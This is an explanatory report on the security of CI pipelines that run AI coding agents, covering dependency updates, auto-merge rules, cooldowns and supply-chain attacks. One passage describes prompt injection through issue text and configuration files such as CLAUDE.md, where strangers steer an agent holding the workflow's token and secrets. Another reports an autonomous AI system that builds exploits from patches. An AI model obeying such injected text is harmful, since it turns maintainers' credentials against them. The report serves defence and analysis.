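# Security of Continuous Integration Pipelines That Run AI Coding Agents: Dependency Alerts, Automated Merges and Supply-Chain Risk

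## How a dependency update reaches a project's pipeline

A continuous integration (CI) pipeline is the set of automated steps that build, test and often release a project's code whenever something changes. Much of that code comes from dependencies, which are pieces of outside code whose maintainers release new versions on their own schedule. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that a typical project has anywhere from tens to thousands of them. Bots watch for new versions and propose them to the project, the pipeline tests each proposal, and some projects then merge it automatically. AI coding agents now work in the same pipelines, where they read text written by strangers while holding the project's credentials.

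### Packages, version ranges and lockfiles

A package is a bundle of code that its maintainers publish under a name and a version number. A registry is a public server that stores and distributes packages, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or crates.io for Rust. A convention called semantic versioning gives each version three numbers, as in 5.6.0. Maintainers raise the last number for a bug fix (a patch release), the middle one for a compatible new feature (a minor release) and the first one for a change that may break programs that use the package (a major release). Neither npm nor PyPI checks that the number matches the contents, so it shows only how the publisher chose to label the release.

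Flavio Copes' *The package-lock.json guide* uses a small example project, notes-api, which depends on the web framework Fastify. The project's manifest, the file in which developers list the packages they want, gives Fastify's version as ^5.6.0. The caret means npm may install 5.6.0 or any later release below 6.0.0, so an install next month could bring in 5.7.0 or 5.8.1. Fastify, a direct dependency of notes-api, has its own dependencies with their own version ranges, and those packages have more. Packages that arrive through another dependency are called transitive dependencies, and the project's developers may never have heard of them.

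A lockfile pins these ranges to exact versions. After an install, npm records in package-lock.json the version it selected for every package, the address that supplied it and a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If someone later swaps the file on the server, the fingerprint no longer matches and the install fails. But if the file was already malicious when npm recorded its hash, the fingerprint still matches and every later install reproduces the malicious file.

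Which versions are installed then depends largely on the command the pipeline runs. `npm ci` installs what the lockfile records and, according to npm, exits with an error if the lockfile and the manifest disagree. The more familiar `npm install` changes the lockfile to match the manifest. If a project has no lockfile, `npm install` chooses a version for every dependency range afresh, as the tutorial site Baeldung shows.

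An npm package can include an install script, which until recently ran automatically when the package was installed. npm 12, whose release The Hacker News (2026) reported in July 2026, blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. According to *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) by GitHub, which owns npm, the block also covers packages that declare no script but contain native code, for which npm used to start a build step automatically. By default, this prevents malicious code in dependencies from running during installation, but it can still run soon afterwards, when the project's tests load and run those dependencies.

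### Events, workflows, runners and credentials

GitHub's pipeline product is GitHub Actions, and other code hosts have close equivalents. A GitHub Actions pipeline starts with an event in the repository, the project's store of code and history, such as someone proposing a change, opening an issue or pushing new code. The event starts a workflow, which is defined in a repository file that specifies which events start which steps and with what permissions. The steps run on a runner, normally a fresh virtual machine that GitHub provides for the run. Each step either runs a command or calls an action, a reusable component that often comes from a third party, so workflows have dependencies too.

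The runner may hold two kinds of credential: secrets and a workflow token. A secret is a stored credential, such as the key that publishes a package to npm. GitHub Actions can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it, according to GitHub's *Secrets*. The workflow token is a temporary credential that GitHub creates at the start of every job (a group of steps on one runner). It is limited to the workflow's own repository and expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. Until then, the token can do whatever the workflow's permissions allow, which may include changing the code.

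### From an advisory to a security update

In a hypothetical example, someone finds a flaw in Fastify 5.6.0, and the maintainers publish 5.6.1 to fix it. Nothing changes in notes-api, because its lockfile still records 5.6.0.

The process starts with an advisory, a published record of a flaw or malware in a package. For a flaw, the advisory lists the range of affected versions, the earliest fixed version and a severity from low to critical. GitHub collects advisories from maintainers, the US National Vulnerability Database and the databases of particular programming languages. Human curators then match each advisory to the right package and check its version ranges against the release history. GitHub sends no alerts for an advisory until they have finished.

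How long that review takes depends on where the report came from. According to Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*, after June 2022 GitHub reviewed, within five days of publication, 95% of the advisories that maintainers had written on GitHub and 78% of those from the national database. In May 2026 the curators published 1,560 reviewed advisories, more than five times the usual monthly number, but still fell behind. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that since mid-April a meaningful share of advisories had taken several weeks to review, although GitHub reviews critical ones first.

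GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that malware advisories, which now cover eight package ecosystems, go out without human review because hours matter when a package is stealing credentials. A false report could name a popular package, so an import run that exceeds a preset number of advisories halts and publishes nothing. Projects have to opt in to malware alerts. The alerts offer no fixed version to move to, and GitHub advises removing the package.

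Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, compares the advisories with each repository's direct and transitive dependencies. If a project uses a version named in an advisory, the bot raises a dependency alert. The alert links to the affected file and gives the severity and the fixed version, if one exists. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* explains that the bot makes this comparison when a new advisory appears and when the project's dependencies change, so a developer who adds a version already named in an advisory also gets an alert.

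If security updates are turned on for notes-api, Dependabot opens a proposed change, which GitHub calls a pull request, and links it to the alert. The pull request updates the dependency to the lowest version that fixes the flaw named in the advisory. Transitive dependencies are harder to update. For npm, Dependabot can raise the version of the parent package to reach the flawed one beneath it. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* says that it cannot do this in other ecosystems, so the project gets an alert but no pull request if the parent must also be updated.

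A version update proposes moving a dependency to a newer release, whether or not a security advisory exists. The project sets a schedule in a configuration file, and Dependabot proposes the latest version of each outdated dependency. By default, it waits until a release is three days old before proposing it. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* describes this wait, called a cooldown, as time for the release to stabilise. Security updates have no cooldown.

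A security update and a version update can move a project to different releases. If Fastify 5.6.1 has been out for three weeks and 5.8.0 for four days, a security update takes notes-api to 5.6.1, which thousands of projects may already have run, while a version update takes it to 5.8.0. While the advisory for 5.6.1 awaits review, Dependabot cannot recognise the release as a security fix, so it treats 5.6.1 as a version update and holds it for the cooldown. When reviews take weeks, a project that automates only its security updates may leave a public fix unapplied for all of that time.

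Most of the updates that bots propose are routine. He et al. collected 540,665 Dependabot proposals from 1,823 active projects, up to February 2022, and classed 6.9% of them as security updates. The median project had received 204 proposals.

### Testing and merging

Dependabot and Renovate are bots that propose dependency updates. Both edit the manifest or lockfile, open a proposed change and attach material such as release notes to help whoever decides whether to accept it. Renovate, which is open source and also runs on hosts other than GitHub, appeared a few months before Dependabot's release in May 2017. GitHub bought Dependabot in 2019 and says the bot now monitors more than 30 million repositories.

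Often nobody decides whether to merge an update. He and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers merged only 32% of the proposals from Greenkeeper, a bot that has since closed. Some developers distrusted updates because an earlier one had broken their code, and others had stopped reading the notifications. To help developers decide, Dependabot shows a compatibility score, the share of other public projects' pipeline runs that passed with the same update, but He and colleagues found the scores too scarce to make much difference.

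A proposed update starts the project's test workflow, and the runner installs and runs the new release before anyone has merged the proposal. For that reason, GitHub gives workflows that Dependabot triggers a read-only token and withholds the repository's ordinary secrets, unless the project loosens the setting (GitHub, 2021).

Auto-merge is a rule that merges a proposed change without a person's decision once set conditions hold. In GitHub's built-in form, someone with write permission switches it on for a given proposal, and the merge follows when all required reviews and status checks have passed, as GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* sets out. (A status check is a pass-or-fail result, typically from a workflow.) For bot proposals a project can have a workflow throw the switch. GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* supplies a model, which tests three things besides the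 repository's own name:

- The author of the proposal is Dependabot.
- The package is one that the project has named in the rule.
- The update is a patch release, going by the version number.

All of these are labels, and an attacker who has taken over a package can keep its name and call a malicious release a patch. The genuine Dependabot will then deliver it. Only the project's tests check the contents of the release, and they can stop a merge only if the project requires them to pass, which is a separate setting that GitHub advises turning on. The model rule also treats security updates and version updates the same, although the case for merging quickly is much stronger for security updates.

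Actual rules are often looser. Nais' *Dependabot auto-merge*, a platform team's guidance, describes a setup that merges all minor and patch updates automatically and leaves major ones to people, except for third-party actions, whose major updates also merge automatically. The developers of GOV.UK, the British government's website, have built their own merging service, which each repository must opt in to. GOV.UK's *Manage dependencies with Dependabot* tells teams to use the service whenever possible, citing the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to apply updates as soon as possible and ideally automatically. It also reports that Dependabot limits how many proposals may be open at once, and that a low limit has in the past left security updates stuck behind unmerged routine ones.

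Once the change to notes-api has merged, 5.6.1 is in the lockfile and the next release will contain it. The release workflow may hold the publishing key and other secrets that the test run never had. To prevent endless loops, GitHub starts no new workflow for most events caused by the workflow token, so a merge made with that token will not trigger a release workflow that runs when new code arrives. Projects that want the whole chain to run unattended may therefore store a stronger credential for the merge step, which an attacker could also steal.

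### Three automatic routes into a project

A bot's proposal is the most visible way for outside code to enter a project. It records the old and new versions, it goes through the tests on its own, and the project can attach conditions to it.

None of this applies when the pipeline resolves a loose version range at build time. If notes-api has no lockfile and its pipeline runs npm install, a new Fastify release can be in the build five minutes after it appears, without anyone having proposed it. Dependabot's cooldown has no effect because Dependabot isn't involved, and a team that has written a careful auto-merge rule may not realise that packages are entering the build without passing through it. Third-party actions raise the same problem. A workflow can refer to an action by a tag such as v4, which the action's owner can point at different code at any time, or by the identifier of an exact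 commit, which always refers to the same code. GOV.UK's guidance cites the March 2025 compromise of the action tj-actions/changed-files, which affected more than 23,000 repositories, as an example of the risk of movable tags. However, a workflow that refers to an action by commit gets no dependency alerts for it, because GitHub raises them only for actions referred to by version number.

Changes by AI agents are the newest route. On GitHub, a developer can assign a dependency alert to Copilot or to a third-party agent such as Codex or Claude, and the agent opens a draft proposal with a fix. Agents also add dependencies while doing other tasks. An agent asked to add PDF export to notes-api may choose a library, install it and edit the manifest. Dependabot mostly moves a project between published versions of packages it already uses, but an agent can introduce a new package, rewrite the code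 around it and alter the tests meant to catch mistakes. If the agent tries the package out on the runner first, the package's code runs before there is any proposal to review.

### What an agent in the pipeline reads and can do

Agents in pipelines also sort issues, review proposed changes, debug failing tests and help with releases, as well as updating dependencies. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that call AI-assisted actions, from 10,792 repositories. An agent in such a workflow receives the maintainers' instructions together with material from the repository, such as files, issues, comments, proposed changes, logs and the output of earlier steps. Depending on its configuration, it can edit files, run shell commands, post comments, apply labels and call GitHub's API.

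On a public project, anyone with an account can write some of that material. In one of the paper's examples, a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository pasted the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt and asked for suitable labels. A later step applied whatever labels the agent returned. Issue text can therefore appear next to the maintainers' instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an AI system will read it, written so that the system treats it as instructions. Configuration-file injection does the same through a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which an agent loads as its owner's instructions.

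The agent acts with the workflow's authority, using its token, its working files and any secrets it can reach. If the agent follows instructions in an issue, a stranger who can only open issues could use the agent to exercise permissions that the maintainers never gave to strangers.

### An unpatched flaw and a poisoned release

While notes-api stays on 5.6.0, it contains a publicly disclosed flaw, and an attacker can use the published fix to find which lines to study. How long the project can safely wait depends on the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Updating quickly is also risky, because the newest version may be a poisoned release, a version of a legitimate package into which an attacker has put malicious code. A project that installs it within minutes does so before anyone has had a chance to notice the malicious code.

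Dependabot's default settings are meant to reduce both dangers. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* explains that the three-day wait exists because attackers use new releases in supply-chain attacks, and that security updates are exempt so that critical fixes are not delayed. But security fixes are also new releases, published from the same maintainers' accounts through the same registry, and an attacker with a stolen account can publish a malicious release that looks like a security fix.

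People who work on the problem disagree about how to respond. Some want security fixes merged at once, because attackers now move faster than any review. Advocates of cooldowns would let new releases age first, while scanners and other users find the bad ones. Others think most of the hurry is misplaced and would fix only reachable flaws, meaning those in parts of a dependency that the project's own code can call. Security engineers who expect a bad release to get through eventually focus on limiting what can be lost if a pipeline is compromised. Some would give the work to AI agents, which can read far more code than a maintainer has time for but also read untrusted text from strangers.

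## The case for merging security fixes at once

People who want projects to merge security fixes within hours point out that the fixes are public. Once Fastify 5.6.1 is out, notes-api, which still runs 5.6.0, is easier to attack than it was the day before, and it stays that way until somebody merges the update and deploys the new build.

### How a fix gives away the flaw

Security releases are often small. The diff between the old and new code may be only a few dozen lines, and it can reveal a good deal about the flaw. If the new version checks the length of some input, the old one probably accepted input that was too long. Maintainers commonly add a test with the fix to keep the flaw from returning, and that test may contain an input that triggers it. The advisory often gives the type of flaw and the circumstances in which it matters.

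An attacker still has to find a way for outside input to reach the flawed code, then turn a crash or a misread value into something useful, such as running commands on the server. This takes skill and patience, which used to be scarce enough to give some protection to projects that were slow to merge fixes.

AI systems can now do much of this work. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 16 November, describes a system that the group's researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system links several AI agents. Without human direction, the agents continuously compare the code of widely used software before and after each patch, infer what the change reveals, draft an exploit (code or input that takes advantage of a flaw) and run it. Google believes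 this is the first time attackers have automated the whole sequence, from studying the flaw to breaking in.

Google's researchers found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims, so some of the operator's attacks had succeeded. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Some of the stolen data may have come from the operator's password-guessing scripts. Still, the system's design depends on victims who have not yet updated. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told reporters that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

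Attackers may be able to work out an exploit for open-source software before the fix is released. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy knew only roughly what a certain flaw was about, but found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit well before the public patch. The software developer Simon Willison took this as a sign that embargoes, the private agreements maintainers have traditionally relied on to keep a flaw quiet until the fix is ready, no longer work. This is one maintainer's account of one flaw, but if it is typical, some attackers will have a working exploit on the day the fix comes out, and a project that waits even a day to merge it will be exposed to them.

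### What the time-to-exploit figures count

The figure that advocates of fast merging cite most is the mean time to exploit, measured from the patch's release and published by Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The negative numbers mean that exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available.

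The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, measures the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that the dashboard's average fell from one week in 2025 to one day in 2026. The two sources' figures for 2025 therefore differ by two weeks, at minus seven days and plus seven days. The dashboard forecasts an average of one minute for 2027.

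An average of this kind can hide attacks that prompt merging would have prevented. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 20 days before the patch and another five flaws six days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet a project that merged each fix on the day of its release would have escaped all five of the later attacks. The mean would be the same if every attack came exactly a week before the patch, but in that case merging at once could not have prevented any of the first attacks.

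Some specialists conclude from the negative figure that faster patching is the wrong goal. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) argues that patching remains necessary but cannot be the decisive defence against an attack that precedes the patch, and recommends moving money towards finding intruders. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, made a similar argument at a conference in Dublin in November 2026. According to Coker's report of the talk, he advised organisations to measure how long they take to mitigate an attack, and to restrict programs and credentials before they hear of any particular flaw.

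Fast patching cannot protect organisations attacked before a patch exists, but attacks do not stop when the patch appears. At least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, before the patches came out, and according to Help Net Security three more did so afterwards. An organisation that patched on the first day, and had not already been breached, was safe from those three later groups.

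The number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before any patch exists, seems to be growing. Otto reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The group acknowledges that its count may be incomplete.

A harder problem for the case is that both averages leave out every flaw not known to have been exploited. If the ten flaws in the example came from a thousand disclosures, that record alone would suggest a 1% chance that a newly disclosed flaw would ever be exploited. The time to exploit measures only how soon an attack comes if one comes. Advocates of speed can answer that nobody knows on the first day which flaws will be exploited, and that an automatic merge has so little downside that a 1% chance justifies it. Whether the downside is that small depends on how often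 the merge breaks the program and how often the new release turns out to contain malicious code.

Mandiant's mean of −7 days is also weak evidence about how soon anyone will attack a small JavaScript package inside a web application. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) bases its metrics on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a blog post about the same report, mentions the figure while discussing espionage groups that break into routers and virtual private network devices. Those devices are a different kind of target from a JavaScript package because they face the internet and every customer has much the same one.

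### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The first week after the fix is unusually well documented because several security companies run honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) give the times of events to the minute. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) covers the findings of Amazon's analysts.

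| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempt at exploitation that Amazon saw | Greig |
| 20 October, 21:57 | First request shaped like an exploit, about 16 hours before the fix | OffSeq |
| 21 October, 08:36 | First scan by a tool bearing the flaws' nickname | GreyNoise |
| 21 October, 13:48 | Official publication of the first flaw | GreyNoise |
| 26 October | US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as known to be exploited | GreyNoise |
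| 28 October, 05:14 | First successful exploitation of a GreyNoise decoy | GreyNoise |

News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready, which explains some of the early exploitation. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reports that mass exploitation began shortly after the patches were released. O'Brien put the first reported attempts at 19 minutes after disclosure.

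All of these early figures count attempts, few if any of which worked. Amazon could not determine whether the attempt of 17 October would have worked against a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). OffSeq's decoys were simple ones that nobody could break into. On 23 October dozens of experts told Greig's publication that no attempt had succeeded and that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but later retracted the report. Hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written by AI, appeared within days of the patch, as Otto notes, but most did not work.

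Working exploits followed. By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts. Two of them, both from the same address, got a decoy to run the attacker's commands. Real victims also appeared that day. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. Mass attacks had still not begun when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

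GreyNoise's decoy servers recorded their first successful exploit six and a half days after publication. On that evidence alone, a server patched on the third day was as safe as one patched in the first hour. But operators had to decide when to patch before they knew the outcome. On 21 October they knew that the flaws were critical and that strangers were already probing for them, but they could not know that a reliable exploit would take another week. exploit_agent's builders are working to shorten that time.

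PHP is also an imperfect example of a dependency update. Most sites get it with the operating system or a ready-made server image, outside the application's lockfile. The flaws go back to version 5.4.0, but OffSeq lists fixed releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5, plus source-code patches for three older versions. Owners running anything older needed a larger upgrade, which an auto-merge rule for patch releases would not have covered. Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions.

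### Flaws in libraries

An attacker can reuse one exploit against many copies of the same server software because each copy answers the same requests in the same way. Someone with a working exploit can scan the internet and try it on every copy. A library is usually harder to attack because the exploit has to pass through whatever program uses it. In notes-api, the flawed function may not be reachable, meaning that the program may never pass it a stranger's input. The attacker must also find out which sites use the library, which is seldom public.

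Some packages that appear in a lockfile as libraries, however, are also run as servers. Developers can, for example, import LiteLLM, which lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface, as a Python package or run it as a server. Suzu Labs reports that attackers exploited one of its flaws, CVE-2026-42208, within 36 hours of the advisory, but gives no details of who did it or how many systems they reached. If the advisory had come out on a Friday evening, the 36 hours would have ended on Sunday morning. An automatic rule would have merged the fix by then, but a maintainer who merges carefully and only on weekdays would not have.

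A larger example came in December 2025, when the maintainers of React, the JavaScript library for building web pages, disclosed a flaw in the part of React that runs on servers. An attacker could use it to run code on a server by sending a single request, without logging in. Applications built on the popular framework Next.js were vulnerable in their default configuration, even if their developers had made no mistakes. Amazon reported that attackers tried to exploit the flaw within hours of its disclosure.

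Fastify belongs with these packages because it receives requests from the internet before any of the developers' own code runs. The evidence from PHP and React is a fair guide to what to expect in notes-api from a flaw in how Fastify reads a request, but a poor guide for a flaw in a package that formats dates on an internal report. Updates that fix these two kinds of flaw look much alike in a list of bot proposals, and a rule that merges every security update at once treats them the same way.

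### How quickly people merge security updates

The case for automatic merging also depends on how slowly people merge fixes themselves. The best detailed figures are now dated. He et al., whose data end in February 2022, found that developers merged about three quarters of Dependabot's security pull requests. An earlier study they cite found that 65% of Dependabot's security updates were merged, most within a day.

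He and colleagues split the security proposals by whether the project had a configuration file for Dependabot's version updates at the time, and set them beside routine updates:

| Kind of proposal | Merged | Median time to merge | Mean time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 70.1% | 0.18 days | 1.76 days |
| Security update, version updates configured | 73.7% | 0.18 days | 3.45 days |
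| Security update, version updates not configured | 76.0% | 0.76 days | 8.15 days |

The medians are short, about four hours and about 18 hours, and automation could not shorten them much. The means are several times longer because a minority of proposals sat for weeks. Automatic merging would help most with these slow proposals, all of which would have been merged too late to stop attackers who exploit a flaw within 36 hours. Some of the projects that merged fastest had in effect already automated merging. One developer told the researchers that tests handled nearly everything and that 99.99% of proposals merged automatically.

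Security updates took longer than routine ones, although 73% of the developers who answered the researchers' survey said they prioritized security updates. He et al. suggest that developers consider some of the flaws irrelevant, and one respondent complained about alerts for development tools that never run in production. If that is the reason, some of the delay was deliberate, and a rule that merges every update would override the developers' judgment.

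These figures probably overstate how well developers keep up with security fixes. The researchers chose active projects that had already merged at least ten of Dependabot's proposals, which excludes everyone who ignores the bot. They measured time from when the bot opened a proposal, which leaves out the weeks that an advisory may spend in review. But an unmerged proposal does not always mean an unpatched project. Of ten closed proposals the researchers examined closely, Dependabot itself had closed nine because a newer release or a manual upgrade had made them obsolete.

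Official deadlines for fixing flaws have been getting shorter, as has the time attackers take to exploit them. According to Suzu Labs, Reuters reported in May 2026 that CISA was considering cutting the default deadline for flaws on its known-exploited list from two weeks to three days. A project that took 8.15 days, as the slowest group in He and colleagues' data did, would meet the two-week deadline but miss the three-day one. Three days would still leave time for a person to read the diff, if someone is available to do it.

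A merged fix also protects nobody until the new code is running. If the team behind notes-api deploys every Thursday, a fix that arrives on Friday waits six days, even if the team merges it within an hour. The team would gain more by deploying security fixes as they arrive than by merging them faster. If the project is a package that others install, its users stay exposed even longer, because each of them also has to install the update.

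## The case for waiting before adopting a new release

Merging a fix within hours makes sense if the new release is safer than the old one, which is not the case when an attacker has taken over the package. Registries usually remove a malicious release within hours or days, so a project that waits longer than that before adopting new releases will probably avoid installing it.

In a November 2025 blog post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, William Woodruff made this argument. He develops zizmor, a tool that checks GitHub workflows for security mistakes. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces cooldowns to 2019, when Renovate added a waiting period for a different reason. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the build of a project that had already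 moved to the withdrawn version.

### How long attacks last

*Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) lists Woodruff's five phases of a supply-chain attack as preparation, a window of opportunity, detection, disabling of the package, and remediation. Preparation can take weeks or months, but users are in no danger until the attacker publishes something. The time from publication to clean-up is usually only hours or days, according to the parts of Woodruff's post quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025).

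Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight, the window of opportunity was shorter than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have kept the malicious code out. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, the backdoor in the XZ compression library, which went unnoticed for five weeks. Woodruff describes the benefit as "an 80-90% reduction in exposure through a technique that is free and easy".

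That percentage gives every attack equal weight, whether it reached a hundred projects or a million. The sample also excludes poisoned releases that nobody has discovered yet, and those have the longest windows.

Leif Dreizler, an engineer at the security company Semgrep, compiled a partly different list that runs to May 2026. Dreizler (2026), in *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages*, gives these approximate windows:

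| Incident | Year | Window |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 2026 | 30 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 2026 | 40 minutes |
| chalk and debug | 2025 | 2 hours |
| axios | 2026 | 3 hours |
| Nx | 2025 | 4 hours |
| tj-actions | 2025 | 1 day |
| Shai-Hulud | 2025 | 1 day |
| Sha1-Hulud 2.0 | 2025 | 3 days |
| XZ | 2024 | 5 weeks |
| polyfill.io | 2024 | 4 months |

Five of the ten attacks were over within four hours, so a one-day cooldown would have outlasted them. A three-day cooldown would have covered seven. Waiting a full week would have added only Sha1-Hulud 2.0, the second wave of a worm that stole publishing credentials and used them to infect more packages. For the attacks on this list, most of the benefit comes from the first day or two of waiting.

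A cooldown would not have helped against every attack with a short window, though. The tj-actions attacker moved existing version tags, so workflows ran the malicious code without anyone adopting a new release. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes the same method in the March 2026 attack on the GitHub action for Trivy, a security scanner. Websites loaded polyfill.io's script directly from its server, so no package manager could delay it.

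GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. It reports that registries pulled the malicious versions of axios, Solana's web3.js, ua-parser-js and Ledger Connect Kit within hours, and that a cooldown could have filtered out most such short-lived releases, but it gives no count to compare with Woodruff's eight in ten. GitHub introduced Dependabot's three-day default cooldown in July 2026 and considers it long enough to outlast most of these attacks without delaying updates more than necessary.

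GitHub also cites the more than 6,500 npm malware advisories it published in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. That figure is a poor measure of how often updates contain malware. In a forum discussion of the blog post, Woodruff, who writes there as yossarian, guessed that there might be 1,000 packages a year with names chosen to resemble popular ones, about ten compromised packages and one malicious maintainer. Dependabot's cooldown doesn't protect against lookalike packages, because the bot only updates packages that a project already has.

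### Two hours of chalk and debug

chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages, are small npm packages that most JavaScript projects contain without their developers having chosen them. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* found the affected packages in about 99% of the environments it measured.

On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, a maintainer of widely used npm packages, fell for an email from npmjs.help, an address unconnected to npm, that asked him to reset his two-factor authentication. The attacker used the stolen credentials to publish malicious versions from 13:16 UTC, according to the University of Calgary's *Inside the Largest npm Hack in History* (2025). Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* (2025) reports 18 affected packages, with more than 2.6 billion combined weekly downloads.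 The malicious code ran in web browsers, where it replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses with the attacker's own.

Accounts differ on how quickly the warning came. The University of Calgary post, which relies on the security company Aikido, says Aikido's monitoring flagged the code within minutes and Junon heard five minutes into the attack. But fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* reproduces a public warning to Junon that says the releases had begun an hour earlier. GitHub and Wiz both put the whole window at about two hours.

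The malicious code reached about 10% of the environments in Wiz's data within two hours. The thieves earned only five cents in one cryptocurrency and $20 in another, according to an estimate quoted in *all to steal a couple dollars* (TheJH, 2025). The damage would have been much greater if they had used those two hours to steal publishing keys.

The clean-up exposed a weakness in cooldowns. Many companies run a private registry, a server that keeps its own copies of public packages, and npm's removal of a release does not delete those copies. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2395497 (CVE-2025-59144)*, Junon published clean versions on 13 September partly to displace them. If a company still had the malicious version of debug in its registry and used a seven-day cooldown, that version was old enough to install from 15 September, while the clean one was blocked until the 20th. A cooldown relies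 on somebody deleting the bad release everywhere the project might fetch it from, so Red Hat told registry operators to purge their caches.

### axios, and OpenAI's signing workflow

axios is a JavaScript library for making web requests. Datadog's *axios npm supply chain compromise* gives its reach as more than 100 million downloads a week, with 174,000 npm packages depending on it.

The attack on Axios began about two weeks before anyone saw a bad release. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the post-mortem by the lead maintainer, who posts as jasonsaayman. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what seem to have been fake staff profiles. They then arranged a video meeting, where a message appeared saying that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. The supposed update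 gave the attackers control of the machine. *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

*axios Compromised on npm* (Kurmi, 2026) reconstructs what followed. At 05:57 UTC on 30 March, the attacker published plain-crypto-js, a harmless copy of a well-known cryptography library. This gave the package a history, since some security scanners flag brand-new packages. The attacker published the malicious version at 23:59 and axios 1.14.1 twenty-two minutes later. The code in axios itself was unchanged from the previous release, but the new release listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency. That package's install script downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote access to the computer. At about 01:00, a second poisoned axios release, 0.30.4, appeared for projects still on the older version line.

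Users noticed at around the same time and opened issues to warn others, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete them. Another developer on the project saw the deletions, alerted the community and contacted npm, which removed both releases at about 03:15. Version 1.14.1 had been available for just under three hours.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that a GitHub Actions workflow used in signing the company's Mac apps downloaded and executed the compromised axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps come from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order of events in the job, but it replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May.

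OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow, which referred to an action by a movable tag instead of an exact commit and had no `minimumReleaseAge`. That setting makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a given age, and a minimum of three hours would have been enough. Dependabot's cooldown would not have helped if the workflow was choosing package versions as it ran.

### Cooldowns in bots and package managers

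A project can replace Dependabot's default with one general delay or separate delays for major, minor and patch releases, and it can exempt named packages.

A package manager applies a cooldown when it chooses versions. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) gives an example with uv, a Python package manager. A project uses LiteLLM 1.80.2 and accepts any later version below 2. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old, and a malicious 1.80.8 came out yesterday. Without a cooldown, an upgrade installs 1.80.8. With a one-week cooldown, uv ignores 1.80.8 and chooses 1.80.6. Because uv applies the same test to transitive dependencies, a package manager with this kind of cooldown would have had two releases to reject in the axios attack, axios 1.14.1 and the plain-crypto-js release it pulled in.

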